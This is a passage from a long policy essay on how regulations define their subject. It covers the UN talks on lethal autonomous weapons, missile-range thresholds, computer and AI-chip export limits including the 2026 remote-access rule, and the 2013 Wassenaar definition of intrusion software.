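Two of these phrases are broader than the wording in earlier drafts. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) described a "functionally integrated" combination that "can" perform the three tasks. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari explains why dropping "functionally" matters. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery that can fire without it. "Functionally integrated" excluded the station because it covered only components with a meaningful link to the weapon. "Operating together" is looser, so in a network where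 any of twenty sensors might spot a target and any of five launchers might fire, the "system" could change from one attack to the next.

The chair told delegates that the new words meant the same as the old ones. Sari doubts this, and points out that the many states that must review new weapons for legality might now have to review equipment that is not a weapon, because it could feed data to one. Weitzel found the same gap in AI statutes, none of which defined "system".

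### A loitering munition, a ship's gun and a drone

Three weapons show how the definitions work. The table applies the wording literally, and governments would dispute some of the results.

| Weapon | US directive | Red Cross | UN text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy loitering munition, sent to search an area | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Covered | Covered | Probably covered |
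| Drone with its autonomous mode switched off | Arguably covered | Not covered while a person picks each target | Covered if the mode is installed |

The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that flies over a chosen area searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a library of hostile radars and, if it finds a match, dives into the radar without human confirmation. A person chooses the area and the category of target (enemy radars), and the machine picks the individual radar. Under sub-paragraph A of the UN text, a system still counts as autonomous when people set only the characteristics of possible targets.

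The same sub-paragraph excludes a system when the people running the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation they had identified. So if a crew locates one radar and sends a Harpy to destroy it, the weapon seems to fall outside the definition for that mission, while an identical Harpy sent to search the next valley is covered. The definition therefore depends partly on how the weapon is used, although the chair described it as resting on capability.

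The Phalanx gun has protected warships since 1980. It searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result with no operator input during that cycle, mostly against incoming missiles. The US directive treats guns like this as autonomous but supervised, and exempts them from its special approval when they defend a crewed ship. Whether the UN text covers the gun depends on the wording about loss of life. Anti-ship missiles have no crew, but the gun can also shoot down piloted aircraft, so it is capable of killing.

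The hardest case is a drone that can attack autonomously but is used only under a pilot's control. Suppose an army buys a small quadcopter that carries a grenade and has software for recognising vehicles. A pilot watches the video and picks every target, and a setting labelled "autonomous attack" stays off. The UN text covers the drone because it has the capability to attack autonomously. The Red Cross wording describes what a weapon does, and this one isn't selecting targets. The word "can" in the US directive suggests that the drone is covered, but "once activated" leaves room to argue that it has been activated only in its piloted mode.

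The argument gets harder the more the army must do before the drone can use the software. The army might need to buy a licence key to unlock the mode, download an update from the manufacturer, or install a program that volunteers wrote for ordinary camera drones. If the last case counts, almost any drone with a camera and a processor is "capable" of autonomous attack, and the definition covers far too much. The group's definition does not specify which of these cases count. Coding agents raise the same difficulty, because it takes only a few seconds to turn off a setting that requires approval for each command.

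### Whether old weapons count

Governments with automated defences have good reason to want them left out of the definition. In 2018 Britain argued that Phalanx could detect a target using parameters that its controller had set, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Britain was using "select" in a much more demanding sense than the Red Cross does. Its argument also makes the test depend on whether a machine reasons, which is harder to establish than whether it fires without an operator.

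China went further in a 2018 working paper, which proposed five features for the weapons under discussion. Two of these were that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A ban limited to weapons with these features would be easy to accept but not very useful, because no army would want such a weapon and the ban would leave every existing system alone.

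Simple devices create the opposite problem. A mine attacks with no operator involved, so a loose definition of autonomy would include it. Sari argues that a mine selects nothing, because it applies no criteria and compares no alternatives. The United States has noted that the Geneva talks have not focused on mines, which the CCW already regulates. Homing missiles are harder to classify. An anti-radiation missile fired at a known radar only refines its aim. But by changing only the settings, its operator can widen the search area and let it attack any radar of a certain type, and it then works much like a Harpy.

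Negotiators spent years debating whether to join the functions with "and" or "or". The November 2024 draft referred to systems that "identify and/or select, and engage" targets. Requiring all three functions narrows the definition, since a state can say that a human did the identifying and that its system is therefore not covered. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that when the chair restored "identify" as a separate requirement in December 2025, he added sub-paragraph A to address this concern. Sari thinks the choice between "and" and "or" matters less than how the operator and the machine divide the work. That seems right, because people and machines share identification and selection even in the Harpy.

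### Capability, design and use

Some delegations proposed definitions based on what a system was designed for or on its primary function, but the group did not adopt them. Before the final session, the chair read an understanding into the record, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said that the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing".

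Defining autonomous weapons by capability closes a gap that mine and laser law left open. A manufacturer can't escape the definition by describing its product as a surveillance drone with an incidental attack mode, and an accuser doesn't need the design papers. The argument for using design or primary function instead is that capability covers too much. A state may own thousands of drones with such a mode but have commanders who forbid its use, and those commanders could reasonably object to being told that they possess autonomous weapons.

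The effect of a broad definition depends on the rules for the weapons it covers. The December 2025 draft prohibited using autonomous weapons only if they cannot comply with the law of war, or if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as that law requires. It set conditions for the rest. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Under it, a broad definition does little harm to navies that use the Phalanx gun, because they can keep it if they meet the conditions. A total ban with the same definition would have required them to give up a defence they have relied on for decades.

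### What counts as human intervention

The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its suggested measures included limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can carry out by itself. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person. Either people should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself. Most of these controls take effect before launch or limit the mission, and none requires a person to approve each shot.

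Türkiye, whose companies export armed drones, stated for the record that references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A state that takes this view and one that expects a person to confirm each target could both accept the sentence as written.

The timing of target verification is also disputed. Under the law of war, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The Red Cross holds that they must finish verifying this before they launch an autonomous weapon. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and nobody knows which radar that will be when a Harpy takes off. On this view, some of the verification has to happen after launch, and the machine does part of it.

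A little human involvement can take a system outside the definition. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that the rolling text would not cover AI decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza, including Habsora, which is said to cross-check phone, image and location data and suggest targets to analysts. An analyst who approves each suggestion after looking at it for a few seconds keeps the system out of scope, much as a nominal approval button could for a commercial agent. An army that wanted to avoid rules on autonomous weapons could therefore keep a person at the last step and automate everything before it.

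### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew while the text was being drafted. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states took that position. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted text as falling short of the progress made in the talks but enough to start negotiations.

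The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate binding rules. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

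Accounts differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that both governments had already opposed a new binding instrument in March, arguing that existing law was sufficient. The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection would have been enough.

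Other governments set out their views during the September session, in transcripts from the United Nations (2026).

| Country | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Proposed starting negotiations at the Review Conference |
| Switzerland | Wanted a more ambitious text; treated the September draft as the minimum and supports the two-tier approach |
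| France, Canada, South Korea | Could accept the September draft; France stressed that it was not a treaty |
| Australia, Japan | Broadly supported the September draft |
| United Kingdom | Praised the draft's balance and wanted it legally and operationally sound |
| Armenia | Wanted the text to address transfers and diversion of these weapons |
| Türkiye | Joined the September consensus; opposes using it as the basis for a binding treaty |
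| United States | Opposes a new binding treaty |
| Russia | Opposes a new binding treaty; blocked formal negotiations in November |

Russia, the United States and Türkiye had all accepted the definition in September, so it did not cause the failure in November. But they accepted it as a description with no duties attached. Türkiye said so explicitly, and paragraph 25 allows later changes. The agreement therefore shows that 128 states can settle on words for a function after some twelve years of talks. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept those words as the scope of a binding rule, because each government would then have to check which of its own weapons they covered.

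The group also removed a paragraph on manufacturing. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In September the chair explained that he took the paragraph out because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The change matters for enforcement because outsiders are more likely to find a factory or a shipment than to observe what a drone does in combat.

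### Checking a function that software can switch on

An inspector can examine a mine's fuse or weigh a submunition, but there is much less to inspect on the drone with the disabled mode. The capability test helps somewhat, since finding the targeting software on board is enough evidence without observing the drone in flight. But finding nothing proves little, because the owner can remove the software for the visit, just as an operator can change a coding agent's permissions.

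Battlefield evidence is not much better. A UN panel of experts reported that in Libya in March 2020, forces used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones with a "fire, forget and find" capability against retreating fighters. Sari notes that even if this account is accurate, it does not establish that the drones selected their targets entirely by themselves. Wreckage looks the same whichever mode the drone was in. Flight logs could show the mode, but the army that flew the drone holds them and can alter them.

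The Geneva drafts offered no solution to this. The December text relied on each state to review its own weapons and on voluntary exchanges about review methods. It provided for no inspectors or declarations. Türkiye added that nothing in the final report should require anyone to share source code or training data, the two things an outside inspector would most want to see.

Hardware might be a partial answer, as it was for the Claymore. A manufacturer could wire a drone's warhead to arm only on a live radio signal from an operator, and an inspector could test the circuit. But armies want autonomous drones largely because jamming cuts the radio link, and a drone wired this way could not attack when jammed.

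## Missiles, computers and AI chips: definitions by performance threshold

A performance threshold uses something measurable, such as how far a missile flies or how fast a chip multiplies, as a stand-in for a dangerous function. An inspector can measure range or speed, but may be unable to show that a drone chooses its own targets. Officials start with the function, such as delivering a nuclear warhead to a neighbouring capital, estimate how much range or computing power it takes, and apply the rule above that number. This works as long as the measurement remains a good indicator of the function and nobody finds a way to perform the function below the threshold.

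### The 500-kilogram, 300-kilometre line

Seven governments, including the United States, Britain and Japan, set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members. Each member applies the shared guidelines through its own export licences, because the MTCR is not a treaty and has no inspectors.

The strictest part, Category I, covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to refuse almost all such exports. The founders chose 500 kilograms as the approximate weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres as a distance that would matter even in a small region. Systems that can fly at least 300 kilometres, but only with a lighter load, belong to Category II, and governments decide on their export case by case.

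The two numbers are linked because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile fired at the best angle lands about v²/g away, where v is its speed when the engine stops and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). At 1,600 metres per second, it lands about 260 kilometres away. If a lighter warhead makes it 10% faster, it lands about 316 kilometres away and exceeds the range threshold with the same engine and fuel.

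A seller could therefore fit a heavy warhead, advertise a range of 280 kilometres and let the buyer replace the warhead with a lighter one. To prevent this, the MTCR tells governments to consider how far a system could fly if its owner traded payload for range. In the early 1990s, the United States and China argued over this trade-off in China's M-11 missile. Its advertised range was just under 300 kilometres with a warhead of about 800 kilograms, and US officials concluded that it would pass 300 kilometres with a lighter one. In October 1994 China, which is not an MTCR member, agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently" capable of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

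Manufacturers still design missiles to stay just under the threshold. Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile with a stated range of 280 kilometres and a payload of 480 kilograms, while its own army's version flies about 500 kilometres. A 480-kilogram warhead can still hold a large amount of nerve agent. In 1993 the members added a purpose-based rule for such cases. Under that rule, governments should normally refuse to export any missile, whatever its range, if they judge that the buyer intends to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

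### Large drones and the US reinterpretations

In 1987 an unmanned aircraft was usually a cruise missile, a target for gunnery practice or a small reconnaissance craft. The later American MQ-9 Reaper carries about 1,700 kilograms and flies about 1,850 kilometres, so it falls into Category I alongside ballistic missiles. US manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to China, which was selling armed drones in the Middle East.

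The United States tried to persuade the other MTCR members to change the rule, but the MTCR decides by consensus and they did not agree. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. Most cruise missiles fly faster than that. In September 2025 the State Department went further, saying it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews exports of crewed aircraft.

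Both positions are defensible. Air forces use a Reaper like an aeroplane, and it normally returns. But anything that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres can deliver a warhead on a one-way trip, whatever its speed, and the founders chose the numbers to represent that ability. The text of the guidelines did not change in either year. The clear number did not fix the rule's scope, because one member could decide for itself what the number applied to. Russia or any other member could do the same for a product it wants to sell.

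### Computer speed from 1992 to 2005

Computers raised a different problem because they kept getting faster. US officials rated them in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. One speaker at a US Senate hearing explained the assumption that the higher a machine's rating, the more likely China could use it for work such as improving its nuclear weapons. A country that has already tested such weapons can use fast computers to simulate further tests.

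*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the licensing threshold rose. From 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers, and the third included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Date | Exporters needed a licence above | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | General |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | General |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for others | Third tier |
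| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones | Third tier |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Third tier |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Third tier |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Third tier |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the speed that defined a supercomputer in 1992. Without revision, the rule would have required a licence to export them.

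Officials set the new limits mainly by looking at what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, and set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit matched the rating of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. This made some sense, since a government gains little by controlling something buyers can get anywhere. But the limit had come to reflect commercial availability and was no longer much of a guide to how dangerous a computer might be.

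### Clusters and the auditors' findings

The thresholds applied to single machines. By the 1990s, engineers could network many ordinary computers to run parts of one calculation at the same time. Each computer in such a cluster was below the threshold, so a foreign laboratory could buy them all without a licence and assemble a cluster well above it.

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000). Engineers had already used off-the-shelf parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President had just announced. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a third-tier country.

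Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff without the vendors' software had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The controls may therefore have slowed foreign laboratories somewhat and made more work for them, but they didn't stop anyone from reaching the controlled speed.

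MTOPS was also a poor unit of measurement. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. In 1997, experts convened by the Defense Department found that the performance of real systems could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. GAO's earlier report *Export Controls* had warned that a higher rating did not show how a machine would perform on a given application.

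The auditors found little analysis of the danger of raising the limit. Congress had required the President to report on every military use that a higher limit would make possible. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments listed 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the President's report of August 2000 covered only 22. When the limit rose again in 2002, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis because the government's case had again focused on which computers were already available.

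GAO recommended a panel of experts to find a better approach. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already studying this, but gave GAO no evidence when asked. GAO later noted that the departments had studied a limited number of options and planned no further action. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export lists, approved a new unit based on trillions of floating-point calculations per second. GAO had already concluded that none of the three alternatives then under study would solve the problem of clusters, although a better unit could rank processors more accurately.

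The United States had also tried to control who used the computers, but enforcing this depended on access to the buildings where they were installed. Russia obtained sixteen IBM machines by evading the licence requirement and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov. After two years of negotiations, it moved them to a commercial centre in the same town. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute. China allowed no checks on delivered computers until 1998, and in 2002 a US official testified that about 700 inspections were overdue.

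### The October 2022 test for AI chips

Twenty years later, US officials returned to performance thresholds to limit China's access to AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, said the chips mattered for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance. In August 2022 it sent notices restricting some exports by two US chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, and on 7 October it issued a general rule (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022).

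The rule covered a chip that met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, came to 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Multiplying by bit length makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, because a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, which leaves the product the same. The second condition shows that officials had learned from clusters that connection speed matters. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave chips idle until those results arrive.

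Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, scored 4,992 on the first condition and exactly 600 on the second. A chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, so Nvidia needed to change only one. Within weeks it announced the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the newer and much faster H100 with the connection cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second.

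Slower connections did reduce performance, but skilled engineers could limit the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers wrote code that let the chips communicate and calculate at the same time.

### The October 2023 formulas

In October 2023 BIS replaced the test. The new rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the condition on connection speed and introduced two formulas:

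- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length.
- Performance density = TPP ÷ the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres.

The 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The main thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres were as follows.

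| Category | Condition |
|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more |
| Upper | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The density measure addresses another possible redesign. If Nvidia cut the A100 design in half and sold the halves as separate chips for customers to mount side by side, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below 4,800. But each would also have half the silicon, so its density would remain about 6.0 and it would still be in the upper category. A quarter would escape with a TPP of 1,248, but buyers would have to connect four times as many chips.

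The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The H100 performs about 989.5 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion on 8-bit numbers, for a TPP of 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368.

| Chip | TPP | Silicon area | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Under the October 2023 lines |
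|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | 2.0 terabytes per second | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 3.35 terabytes per second | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | 4.0 terabytes per second | Not covered |

The H20's TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 but disabled most of its arithmetic circuits, which lowered both its speed and its density. Its density would have put it in the lower category if its TPP had reached 2,400.

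The new formulas covered the A800 and H800, whose processing speeds had never changed, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of roughly 5,300. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower card for China, with a TPP of about 4,700. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the revision as closing loopholes and cites press reports that BIS expected to update the rules at least once a year.

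### Why the H20 was useful despite its score

Neither formula includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. The H20 had more memory bandwidth than the H100, and for some work bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed.

A language model generates one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory and perform about two operations with each. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, that means reading 70 gigabytes and performing about 140 billion operations per token. The chip can do both at once, so the time per token depends on whichever takes longer.

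| Work for one token | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 70 gigabytes | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Performing 140 billion operations | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |
| Maximum speed for one user | 48 tokens per second | 57 tokens per second |

The H20 generates text about a fifth faster than the H100 here, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. The arithmetic circuits in both chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

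The H20's advantage shrinks when one chip serves many users, because the chip can read the parameters once to produce everyone's next token, while the arithmetic grows with each user. On these simplified figures, which leave out the memory that each conversation needs, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users and is almost seven times as fast with several hundred. It has a similar lead in training and in reading long prompts, where the chip can process many tokens together.

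A coding agent needs both kinds of work, since it reads long files and then writes its replies token by token. TPP is a fair guide to how well a chip trains the agent's model but a much poorer guide to how well it runs the model. GAO had made nearly the same complaint about MTOPS, which also left out memory.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips. The controls applied to memory shipped as a separate component. They made it harder for Chinese firms to build their own AI chips but did not cover memory already inside an H20 chip.

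### Licensing changes in 2025 and January 2026

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the notice also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its connection speed or a combination of the two. The published formulas did not change. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice took effect, then took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

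The government soon reversed the policy. In the summer it agreed to grant H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory.

A rule in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2026), put this into effect in January 2026. BIS would consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The rule finally added memory bandwidth to the published thresholds, but it also made faster chips easier to export.

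The test also included conditions beyond the numerical thresholds. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers. The buyer had to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that an independent laboratory in the United States had to confirm each product's technical capabilities, and that exporters had to list intended remote users from China and several other countries. Establishing whether a data centre in Shenzhen is turning away customers it should refuse is much harder than measuring a chip's TPP, which a laboratory can do in an afternoon or so.

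### The November 2026 rule on remote access

All these thresholds controlled where chips went, but a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US rules therefore did not stop foreign data centres from renting chips to customers who could not have imported them.

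The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling, and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

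Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, equivalent to 758 H100s or 2,404 A100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 32 million, so if a company rented a cluster of that size, the data centre's supplier would need a licence. Because the total is measured in TPP, it still does not account for memory bandwidth.

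This time the rule addresses clusters directly. The total applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network as if they were one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by putting 500 H100s in each of two connected buildings. A data centre that buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence at that point. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

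The definition thus depends not only on the chip's specification but also on who the customer is and what they use the computing power for. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a person sees online, because it considers that they do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, a Chinese shopping site or video app could not use large foreign data centres even to rank its listings.

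The exemption fits the rule's aim but is difficult to verify. The same H100s can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night, so an exporter would have to rely on contracts, customer records and whatever the operator can see of its tenants' work. Engineers also increasingly build recommender systems with the same kinds of models that write text, so a customer might, with some justification, call a general-purpose model a recommender.

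The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits. An executive order now requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The change of name did not affect which chips the rule covers, because chips are listed by their technical specifications. It would have caused more trouble for a law that applied to "artificial intelligence".

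Early reactions suggest that the rule is affecting business. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also point to a remaining gap that lets Chinese companies lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

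Smuggling is a separate weakness. Nanos and his co-authors estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records sending to China. Some of this gap has legitimate causes, because China counts where goods were made while Taiwan counts where it first ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. From average prices of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars a unit, they infer that many are AI servers. If they are right, chips that clearly met the definition still reached China, and no change to the formulas would have stopped them.

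### Frequent rewriting and its costs

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the US government changed its chip controls about once a year, and sometimes more often. Critics can fairly say that a definition that needs revising this often has failed Schuett's test of flexibility. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 for months before the revised rule stopped it, and sold the H20 for more than a year.

Much of the rewriting, though, had nothing to do with faulty definitions. In January 2026 the government changed its mind about who should have the H200, and it would have had to amend any definition to reflect that. The A800 and H20 are better evidence of a fault, but even they gave the government part of what it wanted, since the A800 had slower connections and the H20 was much worse at training. The computer limits of the 1990s were worse, because officials raised them repeatedly without establishing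 what the newly permitted machines could do, and clusters had already made the limits easy to exceed.

Clear numbers also have the advantage Kaplow saw in rules, since a distributor can look up a chip's TPP before shipping it. BIS gave a similar reason in a January 2025 rule for factories that make chips designed by other companies. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), was meant to provide "objective, bright-line rules" to help factories spot suspicious orders. A factory may not know what a customer's chip is for, so the rule presumes that certain advanced chips are restricted unless the evidence shows otherwise. One way to rebut the presumption is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which the factory can estimate from the design.

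The alternative is to restrict a particular chip by writing to its maker, as officials did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. They stopped exports of a chip that complied with every published threshold, without waiting for a new formula. But Nvidia had built its stock in reliance on those thresholds, and its 4.5-billion-dollar charge is a measure of what the loss of predictability cost. A government that used such letters routinely would keep up with redesigns better, but its published thresholds would be much less useful to the people who have to follow them.

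Rewriting a threshold is tolerable when the body that sets it can do so quickly. BIS issued most of these rules with immediate or near-immediate effect and took comments afterwards. Changing the MTCR requires the agreement of 35 governments, which is why the United States ended up reinterpreting the drone rule alone. Legislation can be slow too. In 1997 Congress required the President to justify each higher computer limit in a report and then wait six months before the new notification level took effect. By January 2001 President Clinton wanted to abolish the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but the statute still required them.

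## Export controls on software and AI models

Chips have to cross a border physically, where customs officers can count them, but software can be emailed abroad while the sender keeps the original. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. If someone copies it abroad without permission, no government can recall the copy.

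US rules count more than shipping as an export. A company exports controlled source code if it emails the code to another country or shows it to a foreign employee in its own US office. Lawyers call the second case a deemed export. The controls have had two large gaps. They generally do not apply to software that its owner has published for anyone to download, and until 2026, officials treated software used over the internet like rented chips, so remote use did not count as an export.

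Since 2013, governments have tried defining controlled software by its function, by the computing power used to train it, by its brand name and by a mixture of criteria.

### The 2013 definition of intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for breaking into computers to its export lists. Researchers had recently found commercial European spyware aimed at activists in Bahrain. Instead of listing products, the members defined a function, which they called intrusion software. A program had to meet both parts of the definition:

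- its makers "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat protective countermeasures, such as a sandbox, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the computer;
- it extracts or changes data on the device, or it alters the normal path of another program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The members exempted a few kinds of software by name, including debuggers and copy-protection programs. They also left intrusion software itself uncontrolled, and instead controlled the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, and the technology for developing it. A firm that ships a server for commanding spyware is therefore exporting a controlled item, but a journalist who flies home with the spyware on her phone is not.

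The trouble was that defenders and attackers write much the same programs.

| Program | Defeats a protection | Extracts data or redirects a program | Why someone wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police spyware for phones | Yes | Yes | To watch a suspect secretly |
| Demonstration of a browser flaw | Yes | Yes | To persuade the browser's maker to fix it |
| Penetration-testing kit | Yes | Yes | To break into a client's network at the client's request |
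| Backup program | No | Yes | To copy files in case a disk fails |

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a browser. Software companies receive many vague bug reports, so she writes a short program that uses the flaw to escape the browser's sandbox and open the computer's calculator, to prove that an attacker could open anything. Her program fits both parts of the export-control definition of "intrusion software", even though she wrote it to report a flaw. The program is not controlled, but the tool she used to generate it and her explanation of how it works might be. If she sends that explanation to the browser maker's engineers in Munich, she may be exporting controlled technology.

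### The abandoned US proposal and the repairs

A Wassenaar decision takes effect in a member country only when that country writes it into its own law. In May 2015 BIS, the US export control agency, proposed requiring a licence to send the new items to any country except Canada. It would normally have refused applications for products that included rootkits, which hide deep in an operating system, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

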